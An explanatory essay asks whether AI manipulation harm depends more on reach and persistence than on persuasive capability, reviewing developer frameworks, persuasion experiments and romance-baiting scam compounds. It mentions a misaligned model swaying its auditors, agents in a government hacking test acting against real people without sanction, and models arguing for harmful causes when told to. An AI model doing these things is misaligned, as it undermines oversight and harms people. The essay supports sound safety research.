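# Does harm from AI manipulation depend more on reach and persistence than on model capability?

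## The claim and the terms it needs

AI manipulation is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do by getting around their reasoning. Several companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, count it among the risks of their products. One approach is to measure, before release, how well a model can change people's minds, and to add safeguards if that ability passes a set level. Critics doubt that this ability mainly determines how much harm manipulation does.

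The doubt comes from comparing two settings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal of winning them to one side. A control group flipped through information cards favoring the same side. Everyone then rated the belief again and decided whether to back it, first in principle and then with money. Contact ended after a debriefing.

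The staff of a fraud office message very large numbers of strangers, most of whom never answer, and follow a script with the few who do. In romance-baiting, they build an online relationship with the victim over weeks of conversation before steering the victim into a fake investment. The staff don't need to be gifted talkers. If offices like this do more harm than a brilliant persuader who meets each person once, then a developer who tests how persuasive a model is in one conversation may be measuring the wrong thing.

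### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure them

Akbulut and colleagues use *persuasion* to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or degrading the target's reasoning, for instance by playing on a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Deception*, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. *Rational persuasion* gives the target facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the target's scrutiny.

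Manipulation is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion in data, because a lie and a sound argument can have the same effect on someone. *Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the model, compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it includes both kinds of influence. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. To study propensity, they gave the model similar hidden goals under two sets of instructions. One set told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The other did not, and also told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or actions changed, so counting tactics in transcripts does not measure efficacy.

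Akbulut and colleagues tie the two measures to two kinds of harm. In their view, manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it fails to respect the target's capacity to decide. It causes harm in the outcome only if the attempt works and the change goes against the target's interests. The dispute over reach and capability is almost entirely about outcomes, which are harder to study in a laboratory. Ethics boards won't let researchers seriously harm participants, so the experiments use small stakes as a stand-in for large ones.

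The remaining terms describe the contact and its recipient. *Reach* is the number of people who receive the manipulative contact, which can be far below the number of messages sent. *Persistence* is how long and how often the same person receives it. *Durability* is how long a change in belief or behaviour lasts after contact ends. Persistent contact doesn't always have durable effects. A month of daily messages may leave an impression that fades in a week, while the effect of one conversation may last a year. *Vulnerability* means traits or circumstances that make someone more likely to be manipulated, or more likely to lose a lot if they are. Loneliness might make someone easier to manipulate, and a large retirement account might increase what they lose. *Personalization* is the tactic of exploiting such differences by fitting messages to what the sender knows about one person.

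In the comparison with reach and persistence, "capability" means a model's skill at changing the mind of a person it is already talking to. In ordinary English, a model that can hold ten thousand conversations at once without staff is also more capable than one that cannot, but that ability affects harm by extending reach, so it belongs under reach.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards once testing shows a model has reached it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum set of capabilities each would require.

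Flynn, King and Dragan announced such a level for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of people's interactions with the model and must reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the damage that human fraudsters already do does not count.

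Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory, calls research on severe risks from manipulation "nascent", and warns that the level may change substantially. The definition contains no numbers, so the company's assessors decide how many points on a belief scale would count as substantial, and in which contexts.

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind staff run what the company calls early warning evaluations and compare the results with an alert threshold. This threshold sits slightly below the critical level so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. If a model crosses the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, the company develops safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, account moderation or identity checks, then tests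 how well they hold up and estimates the remaining risk. It must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. The company can release the model externally only after an internal governance body accepts that argument.

Google DeepMind also recommends "security level 2+" for models at this level, which is the second level of a scale from the research institute RAND plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It argues against costlier measures, saying that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can mount defences.

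Assessors consider reach only for a model that has already met the threshold. When they estimate its remaining risk, they may consider the scope of the deployment, since a small private release may be much less dangerous than a public one. Google DeepMind deems a model below every threshold acceptable to deploy because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. This inference is central to the question, and it holds if large-scale manipulation is limited mainly by persuasive skill, but not if a mediocre persuader with a hundred million users, or a few thousand criminal ones, can still do severe harm.

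Two points soften the criticism. Google DeepMind says that its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework, and that what it learns from monitoring released models feeds back into its assessments. The definition could also cover persistence, since "interactions" could stretch over months, although the published experiments used a single session. However, the framework has no early tier for manipulation. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but short of severe. These cover only weapons of mass destruction and models that might evade human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The definition is so open that how it applies depends heavily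 on that judgment.

### What OpenAI does with persuasion

OpenAI took a similar approach at first but later moved away from it. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 beta, OpenAI tracked four risks (persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy) and graded each from low to critical. By spring 2025, its recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

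Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed persuasion from its list of risk categories. OpenAI said the framework covers only severe harm, such as an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), interpreted the change as a shift from treating persuasion as a core risk to leaving it to society and regulators, or to ordinary usage rules.

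OpenAI has five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these persuasion fails. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only the last as a technical ground for excluding persuasion, and objected that persuasion might well be impossible to stop or undo once it had started. "Net new" looks like at least as large an obstacle. A risk is net new only if nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021. Offices dedicated to committing fraud already existed by then, so AI-assisted fraud would qualify only if it were much bigger or much cheaper than theirs. A test of one conversation cannot show whether it is, because that depends on how the fraud works at scale.

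OpenAI still applies the 2025 text. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it promised to revise the framework, but it gave as reasons a security incident and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra, and did not mention persuasion. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it still used the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. No replacement had appeared by November.

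OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but sets tiers of model capability only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing models beforehand. Another leading developer puts the emphasis on testing before release, though both describe their understanding as early.

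### What "matters more" can mean

A simple product helps to sort out the disagreement:

expected harm = people contacted × share who engage × chance of success per engaged person × loss per success

In symbols, H = N × e × p × L. The chance of success, p, depends on the persuader's skill, the persistence of the contact, and the person's vulnerability. A pre-release efficacy test helps estimate p for the level of persistence the experimenters chose and the kind of people they recruited, but it provides little information about N, e or L.

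In an invented example, a fraud operation contacts 1,000,000 people. Of these, 1% (10,000) engage, and 2% of those who engage (200) end up paying. Each victim loses $20,000, so the total harm is $4 million. Doubling the number of contacts, the engagement rate, the share who pay, or the loss per victim, while keeping the other three fixed, raises the total to $8 million. Because harm is the product of these factors, each has the same proportional effect, and it makes no sense to ask which matters more "in itself".

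The claim that reach matters more than capability must therefore mean something else. One of a few possibilities is that reach *varies more* between real cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one operation contacts 1,000 people and succeeds with 1% of them, while another contacts 1,000,000 and succeeds with 3%. If everything else is equal, the second does 3,000 times the harm, with a factor of 1,000 coming from reach and a factor of 3 from the success rate. On a logarithmic scale, where products become sums, reach accounts for about 86% of the gap. Reach would then be a good first thing to check when telling dangerous operations from trivial ones.

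The claim could also mean that reach is cheaper to raise than capability. If $10,000 buys either twice as many contacts or a 10% higher success rate per conversation, a fraudster will buy the contacts, and harm will grow through greater reach, whatever the pattern in past cases. But AI may change both prices.

The last is that capability *has saturated* and reach has not. Capability has saturated when further gains in skill barely raise the chance of success. A success rate of 2% could in principle rise fifty-fold, but a rate of 60% could not double. In practice the ceiling may be much lower than 100%, if most people would refuse to hand over their savings to anybody. Reach is also limited by the number of people to contact and the number of messages each will read.

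These readings can give different answers. Reach might explain most of the difference in harm between past frauds and yet be close to its limit for the largest operators, so the next increase in harm would have to come from something else. The first reading can be tested by comparing real cases, the second by examining operators' costs, and the third by running experiments that vary skill or length of contact.

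The product is a simplification. Its factors affect one another. A better opening message raises both the share of people who engage and the chance of success, and a human fraudster who spends weeks on one victim has less time for others. Doubling a model's skill, however skill is measured, need not double p. Vulnerability affects both p and L, because the people most likely to give in may also have the most to lose. L therefore has to be the average loss among actual victims, not among everyone who engaged. Durability also affects L, but how much depends on the type of harm. If a voter's changed opinion fades before election day, it has done no harm, but a fraud victim who realizes the mistake the morning after a bank transfer has usually still lost the money.

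### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the critics' claim is that capability tests are incomplete, because a developer cannot tell how much harm will follow from releasing a model just from how persuasive it is in a test. Given the product above, this is close to undeniable, and neither company's documents conflict with it. Google DeepMind takes the scope of deployment into account once a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI prefers to monitor. The weak form supports adding measurements of real use to existing tests.

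The strong form of the claim is that differences in reach and persistence account for more of the harm than differences in capability do, on at least one of the readings of "more". This is an empirical claim and could well be false. If it is true, a threshold defined by capability is the wrong trigger, because a model could do severe harm without reaching it.

There are three competing positions on the strong form of the claim. The first is that capability matters most, because changing the minds of the people contacted takes skill, and a sufficiently skilled model would make possible harms that no amount of scripted messaging can achieve. The second is that reach and persistence matter most, because ordinary skill is already enough, and harm grows with the number of people an operation contacts and how long it keeps contacting them. The third is that attention is the limit, because people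 have to take in a message before they can accept it, and most people ignore most of what reaches them, so neither more skill nor more messages will raise harm by much.

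## The case for testing what the model can do

A developer has to release a model to find out how many people it will reach or how long they will keep talking to it. By the time the developer has that data, some of those people may have lost money. Persuasive skill is easier to check early, because researchers can measure it on paid volunteers, with stakes of a few dollars, and explain everything to them afterwards. This is the most practical argument for capability tests, and it doesn't depend on skill being the largest cause of harm. Skill only has to matter enough for a bad result to justify changing the developer's plans while that is still easy to do.

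Developers can't monitor or cut off the use of some models after release. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run a small one on a laptop. When people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't count conversations, notice a suspicious pattern or close an account.

### One well-placed target

The case is stronger when harm depends on a single person. In the product H = N × e × p × L, the number of people contacted, N, is then 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finance officer can release $400 million, and that a model that has the officer's attention has a 1% chance of persuading them to send it to a thief. The expected loss is $4 million, the same as in the earlier example of an operation that contacted a million people. Raising the chance to 5% raises the expected loss to $20 million without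 contacting anyone else.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that a model with the wrong objectives could also use persuasion to sway the judgment of the people who audit it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a related worry that an AI that cannot yet do much by itself might persuade people to do things for it. An AI might even contact people without a human operator. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents in a British government hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

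Organisations often protect large decisions by requiring a second signature. If the model has a 5% chance of convincing each of two officers, and they decide independently, it has a 0.25% chance of convincing both. The second signature makes the decision much safer, but it also makes the outcome more sensitive to the model's skill at persuasion. Doubling the chance of convincing each officer to 10% quadruples the chance of convincing both, to 1%.

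The single-target argument rules out reach as a factor, but not persistence. An auditor may work with the same model for months, and if long contact wears people down, its duration could matter more than the model's skill in any one exchange. Existing experiments are also weak evidence about a trained auditor who expects to be manipulated, because experimenters have mostly measured average changes in the opinions of online volunteers with little at stake.

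### Skill outside the human range

People who doubt that skill matters much usually base their view on past fraud and propaganda, nearly all of it by humans. If those humans were about equally persuasive, reach would explain most of the differences in harm between past cases, even if differences in skill mattered a lot outside that narrow range.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) sorts persuasive ability into rough tiers, from the median person, through the median professional at their own job and the best humans, to superhuman. Nobody has a track record for the top tier. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

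This argument supports caution, but it can't supply an estimate. A superhuman persuader might talk most people out of their savings, or might do barely better than a good salesperson because people have firm limits on what they will agree to. Experiments are the only way to narrow this down before release.

### What Google DeepMind's experiments found

The most direct attempt by a developer to test what a model can do is a set of nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, one for each pairing of three subjects with three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India through crowd-work platforms. In each subject, about a third of the participants saw only the information cards. The rest talked either to a model ordered to use manipulative tactics (the "instructed" version below) or to the same model without those orders (the "goal-only" version).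 The cards were slanted too, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, then could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then discuss the plan with a professional adviser and stake a further bonus of about a dollar on it. The health experiments offered two dietary supplements, one more effective and one with a lower risk of side effects. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial lasting a few days. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

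Akbulut and colleagues scored two kinds of belief change. Participants who began neutral or on the model's side could move further toward that side, and those who began on the other side could switch. The table shows where the experimenters found statistically significant differences when they combined the data from the countries.

| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Agreed to act in principle | Committed money |
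|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | No difference |
| Finance | Both versions beat the cards, and the instructed one did best | Both versions beat the cards | No difference | Both versions beat the cards |
| Health | The goal-only version did worse than the cards | The instructed version beat the goal-only version and the cards | No difference | No difference |

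The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and it moved money only in finance. The weak health result may have little to do with persuasive skill. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing, so the model had a harder comparison to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. A developer who tested only one of these two domains would have judged the model a poor manipulator from the health results or a good one from the finance results.

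Results also differed between countries on every outcome in every subject. India differed from the other two in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in principle and with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. These comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they show how readily people in each country changed their beliefs or agreed to act, which isn't quite the same as how much the model influenced them. Some of the gap could come from differences in how people answer surveys.

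To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, among them appeals to fear or guilt, maligning outsiders, false promises and false urgency. The instructed version used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies. The goal-only version did so in 8.8%, although it had been told not to deceive. Yet the instructed version did no better on any of the policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning outsiders and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. The experimenters did not adjust these correlations for the number of comparisons. A model may well appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, in which case the appeal would not be the cause of the smaller change.

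This evidence only partly supports the capability position. Talking to a current model changes beliefs, and sometimes spending, more than slanted text does. But the effect depends so heavily on the subject and the population that no single number measures how manipulative the model is. A capability threshold needs such a number, or at least a rule for combining several.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, in one-to-one conversations that involved no real harm. They did not examine models as tools for producing propaganda, effects on groups or whole societies, or highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people. They name mental health, companionship and romance as settings for future work. Romance-baiting involves several of the things they left out. In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds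 that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors" and says the company will next study audio, video, images and models that act as agents. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, but its experiment had only 233 participants.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

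Persuasive skill does not rise in step with general ability, according to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). If so, developers can't predict it from a model's size and need experiments to measure it. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political questions, for nine minutes on average, and compared their opinions with a control group's on a scale from 0 to 100.

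A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Post-training, when developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness.

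The team also tried to make models more persuasive. In the method that worked best, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also made a small model that runs on ordinary hardware at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

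Instructions mattered too. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's own values. The team also tested personalization by giving models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions facts such as age and party. This added an average of 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method of personalizing added more than a point. These results are good evidence about political arguments fitted to a short profile, but much weaker evidence about a persuader who has spent a month learning why someone is lonely.

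When the team combined the most effective choices, the estimated shift rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. About 30% of the checkable claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, the model made more false claims and was no more convincing.

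So a developer has to measure persuasion directly, repeat the test after each round of post-training, and try the prompts and add-ons a determined misuser would try. This supports capability testing, but the result for small models complicates the claim that capability drives harm. If people with modest resources can make a cheap model as persuasive as a leading one, a threshold applied only to leading models will miss them. And once nearly everyone has access to roughly the same skill, differences in how much harm they do must come from other factors, such as reach.

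*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven later models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. It counted how many people ended up on the model's side, so its percentages aren't comparable with points on an opinion scale. In August 2025, talking with a model raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing the same case raised it by 13.5. Models raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by about 14 points, and an advertisement raised it by about 6. The advertisement's figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study because the new video failed to display.

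This comparison is fair for judging what a campaign might buy, but not for judging skill, because the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. Some of the advantage probably comes from taking up more of the person's time.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The overall estimates are imprecise, but the order was the same on both issues. The best model was about 1.6 times as effective as the worst, so a test can distinguish between models. That range is narrow, however, compared with the difference in audience size between a small operation and a large one.

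Their results also complicate the advice to concentrate on facts. Across conversations, citing sources and numbers was not associated with how much people were persuaded, while urging them to take a concrete step, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. Instructing models to concentrate on information, which had worked in the *Science* experiments, helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20% to 11%. A tester who used the same prompt on every model could therefore badly underestimate one of them.

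### Models against trained humans

A 2026 paper by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a team partly based at the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI models with human persuaders, a much harder test than comparing them with advertisements or information cards. The persuaders argued for British policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary crowd workers moved people 4.7 points. The top tenth of entrants in an online persuasion tournament moved them 7.2 points, and professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their work, moved them 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3, even with the advantages of choosing the issues, being paid to research them and competing for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models moved people about 13 points, and none of the 275 humans in the debater and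 crowd-worker groups had an estimated effect above the models' average.

The team then tried to help 43 of the debaters catch up in two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw how well each of their old conversations had worked and looked at what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

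The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the team held the AI to human message length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants hardly noticed the inaccurate ones.

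The tie weakens the argument from superhuman skill. At equal speed, the models were no more persuasive than the best-prepared humans. Their advantage came from writing more, which helps only if the other person is willing to read several hundred words at a time. An auditor reading a model's reports would probably do that, but someone exchanging short messages with a supposed romantic partner would not. A fraudster who wants a model to pass for human also has to give up much of the advantage. Even so, a slowed-down model matched coached champions, whose effect was about twice that of ordinary crowd workers. A fraud office that now employs ordinary people might therefore gain a good deal from a model that types no faster than they do, if skill at arguing about policy carries over to winning a stranger's trust, which nobody has shown.

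Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion with real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This shows that the model can change behaviour as well as stated opinions, but the stakes were too low to show how people would act with their savings.

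Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This is reassuring about elections far in the future, but much less so about a bank transfer, which someone can make before the effect fades.

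### Whether a model will try

A model's skill at persuasion does no damage if the model refuses to use it. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures how readily a model tries to persuade. One model tries to win over another that plays a skeptical human, and a third judges whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it works. The 600 topics range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and violent crime. Because no humans take part, the researchers can cover subjects that no ethics board would allow in an experiment on people.

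Many leading models were often willing to argue for harmful positions when told to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made a case for joining the terrorist group ISIS. Techniques for getting around safety training made such attempts more common. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapted the test by not telling models to persuade. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made no attempt to persuade on the clearly harmful topics, even when the researchers pushed its internal state toward an "evil" personality, so for that model, at least, the danger came from whoever wrote the instructions.

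Kowal and colleagues count failed attempts partly because a message that fails with one person may work on another, or at scale. That is an argument about reach, and it fits poorly with the idea that a model's skill is the main thing to measure. It also means that a low success rate in a persuasion experiment doesn't justify ignoring a model that will argue for anything.

### Someone has to be listening

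All of the human experiments used paid participants who had agreed to take part. The teams measured p, the chance of success with someone already engaged, and their design kept e, the share of people who engage, close to 1. Outside the laboratory, persuaders first have to get people's attention, and the difficulty of doing so may outweigh any difference in skill.

The researchers who ran the experiments say much the same. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues write that they don't know whether people will voluntarily sustain long, demanding political discussions with an AI, and they call this a "critical bottleneck." The 2026 paper grants that exposure to a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that turning persuasive ability into meaningful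 influence may be harder than the laboratory results suggest. Linch thinks that current models beat professionals in the laboratory but probably not in the world, and Tadepalli goes further and writes that the laboratory results do not carry over.

Defenders of capability testing reasonably reply that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. A developer worried that its own assistant might slant its advice already knows that people will talk to it. Auditors also read what the model writes as part of their job. On this view, the objection applies mainly to strangers who send unwanted messages, and much less to the products the tests are meant to assess.

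They can also argue that laboratory conditions make persuasion easier. If a model can't change the minds of people who are paid to stay and read, it is unlikely to do better with people who can close the window. A poor result would then be good evidence of safety, even though a strong result wouldn't prove danger. This reasoning works for brief contact, because people are rarely more attentive than they are in the laboratory. It fails for contact that lasts weeks, because a ten-minute conversation can't show how much the same model, or a mediocre human with a script, could influence someone after gaining their trust.

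## The case from scripted fraud

The view that reach and persistence matter more than capability draws much of its support from fraud, especially romance-baiting. Proponents argue that if scammers with ordinary persuasive skill can empty people's savings accounts by following scripts, exceptional skill isn't what causes great harm.

This argument relies on the factual claims that the people doing the talking are ordinary and that the harm is very large. The evidence for both is good, but it is less clear whether the conclusion follows from them.

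### How a romance-baiting operation works

Outsiders know about these operations mostly from people who got out. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of these were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, the interviewers took notes instead of recording. They found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample probably leaves out workers who are still inside or don't want to talk.

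The fraud has three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message many strangers and continue only with those who seem to have money and to be open to a new relationship. In the Line stage, they pose as someone attractive and successful, write to each person daily for weeks or months, and eventually bring up investing. In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over, show the victim invented profits on a fake investment site, and press for larger and larger payments until the victim runs out of money or breaks off contact.

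Gressel and colleagues worked out the roles of about 300 staff in one division in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that people in the division's personnel department confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on Hook and Line. The remaining 40 or so handled the Sinker stage, but they also set strategy, laundered money and ran the technology, so the number who talked victims into paying must have been smaller.

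The researchers apply the 87% figure to this kind of fraud in general, although it comes from a single division and compounds vary a lot. The figure also combines Hook, which is mostly a matter of reach, with Line, which is mostly a matter of persistence. It therefore shows that the syndicate spent most of its labour on the two together, but not which of them took more.

### Who does the talking

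Workers follow playbooks that tell them what to write, how to answer objections and how to stay in character. According to Gressel and colleagues, this lets people with no experience start quickly and makes the operation less dependent on anyone's social skills. One Malaysian survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". The same person described extensive training in emotional support and personality types, so the workers aren't complete amateurs. But after some weeks of training, they still have much less experience than the professional canvassers in the AI experiments, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

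Some of the written material is elaborate. In April 2026 Thailand's military showed journalists a compound in O'Smach, Cambodia, that it had seized during a border conflict. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a 24-page character sketch that lay on a desk there. It left a worker very little to invent when playing "Mila", a woman who had supposedly made a fortune trading gold options. In the sketch, Mila had lost her husband to leukemia when their daughter was a baby, and as a child she had gone to live with an uncle in South Africa after other girls bullied her.

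How syndicates recruit also suggests that they aren't looking for gifted persuaders. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. Recruiters had deceived most of them about the work, the conditions or both. Recruiters do ask for language skills. According to Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, advertisements linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and several other European languages.

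Once inside, many workers can't leave. Survivors told OHCHR that managers took their passports, made them work 16 hours a day or more, and tortured members of low-performing teams in front of the others. A Thai survivor described a target of $9,500 a day, with fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound for those who missed it. A Bangladeshi survivor had to sign a contract promising $200,000 in profit over 18 months, or about $365 a day. The higher target reflects the pressure on workers, but it can't be typical of what they bring in. If all 300,000 met it every day, they would take more than $1 trillion a year, far above any estimate.

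Syndicates replace people easily, which is the best evidence that individual talent isn't scarce. OHCHR reports that after police raids, compounds often reopen or move and quickly replace the workers who got out. Seong Jae Shin, an analyst at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), said of raided centres, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped", according to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Many operations had moved to villas and other smaller properties. An operation that depended on a few hundred exceptionally persuasive workers could hardly carry on after losing them.

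### How much people lose

In its latest report, from July 2026, UNODC estimates that scams in 2025 caused losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The estimate counts only money lost by people living in the Asia-Pacific region (McPherson 2026, Reuters), so it leaves out American and European victims, whom the compounds also target. It also covers scams in general, not only those run by the compounds.

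UNODC (2024) had earlier estimated 2023 losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) describes the rise since then as at least a tripling in two years. The top of the range tripled and the bottom rose almost fivefold, but some of the increase comes from the new estimate covering two more rich countries.

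OHCHR cites an estimate of $43.8 billion a year for compounds in the Mekong region, where about three quarters of all the compounds are. Divided among 300,000 workers, that would be about $146,000 each. The two numbers come from different sources and don't cover quite the same area, so this is only a rough guide to scale. But it shows how a very large total can come from individually unremarkable workers if there are enough of them.

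American figures are more detailed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center and $20.9 billion in reported losses, 26% more than in 2024. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of those losses. The FBI describes these frauds as "long-term scams" that rely on psychological manipulation, and says organized groups in Southeast Asia run most of them using trafficked workers.

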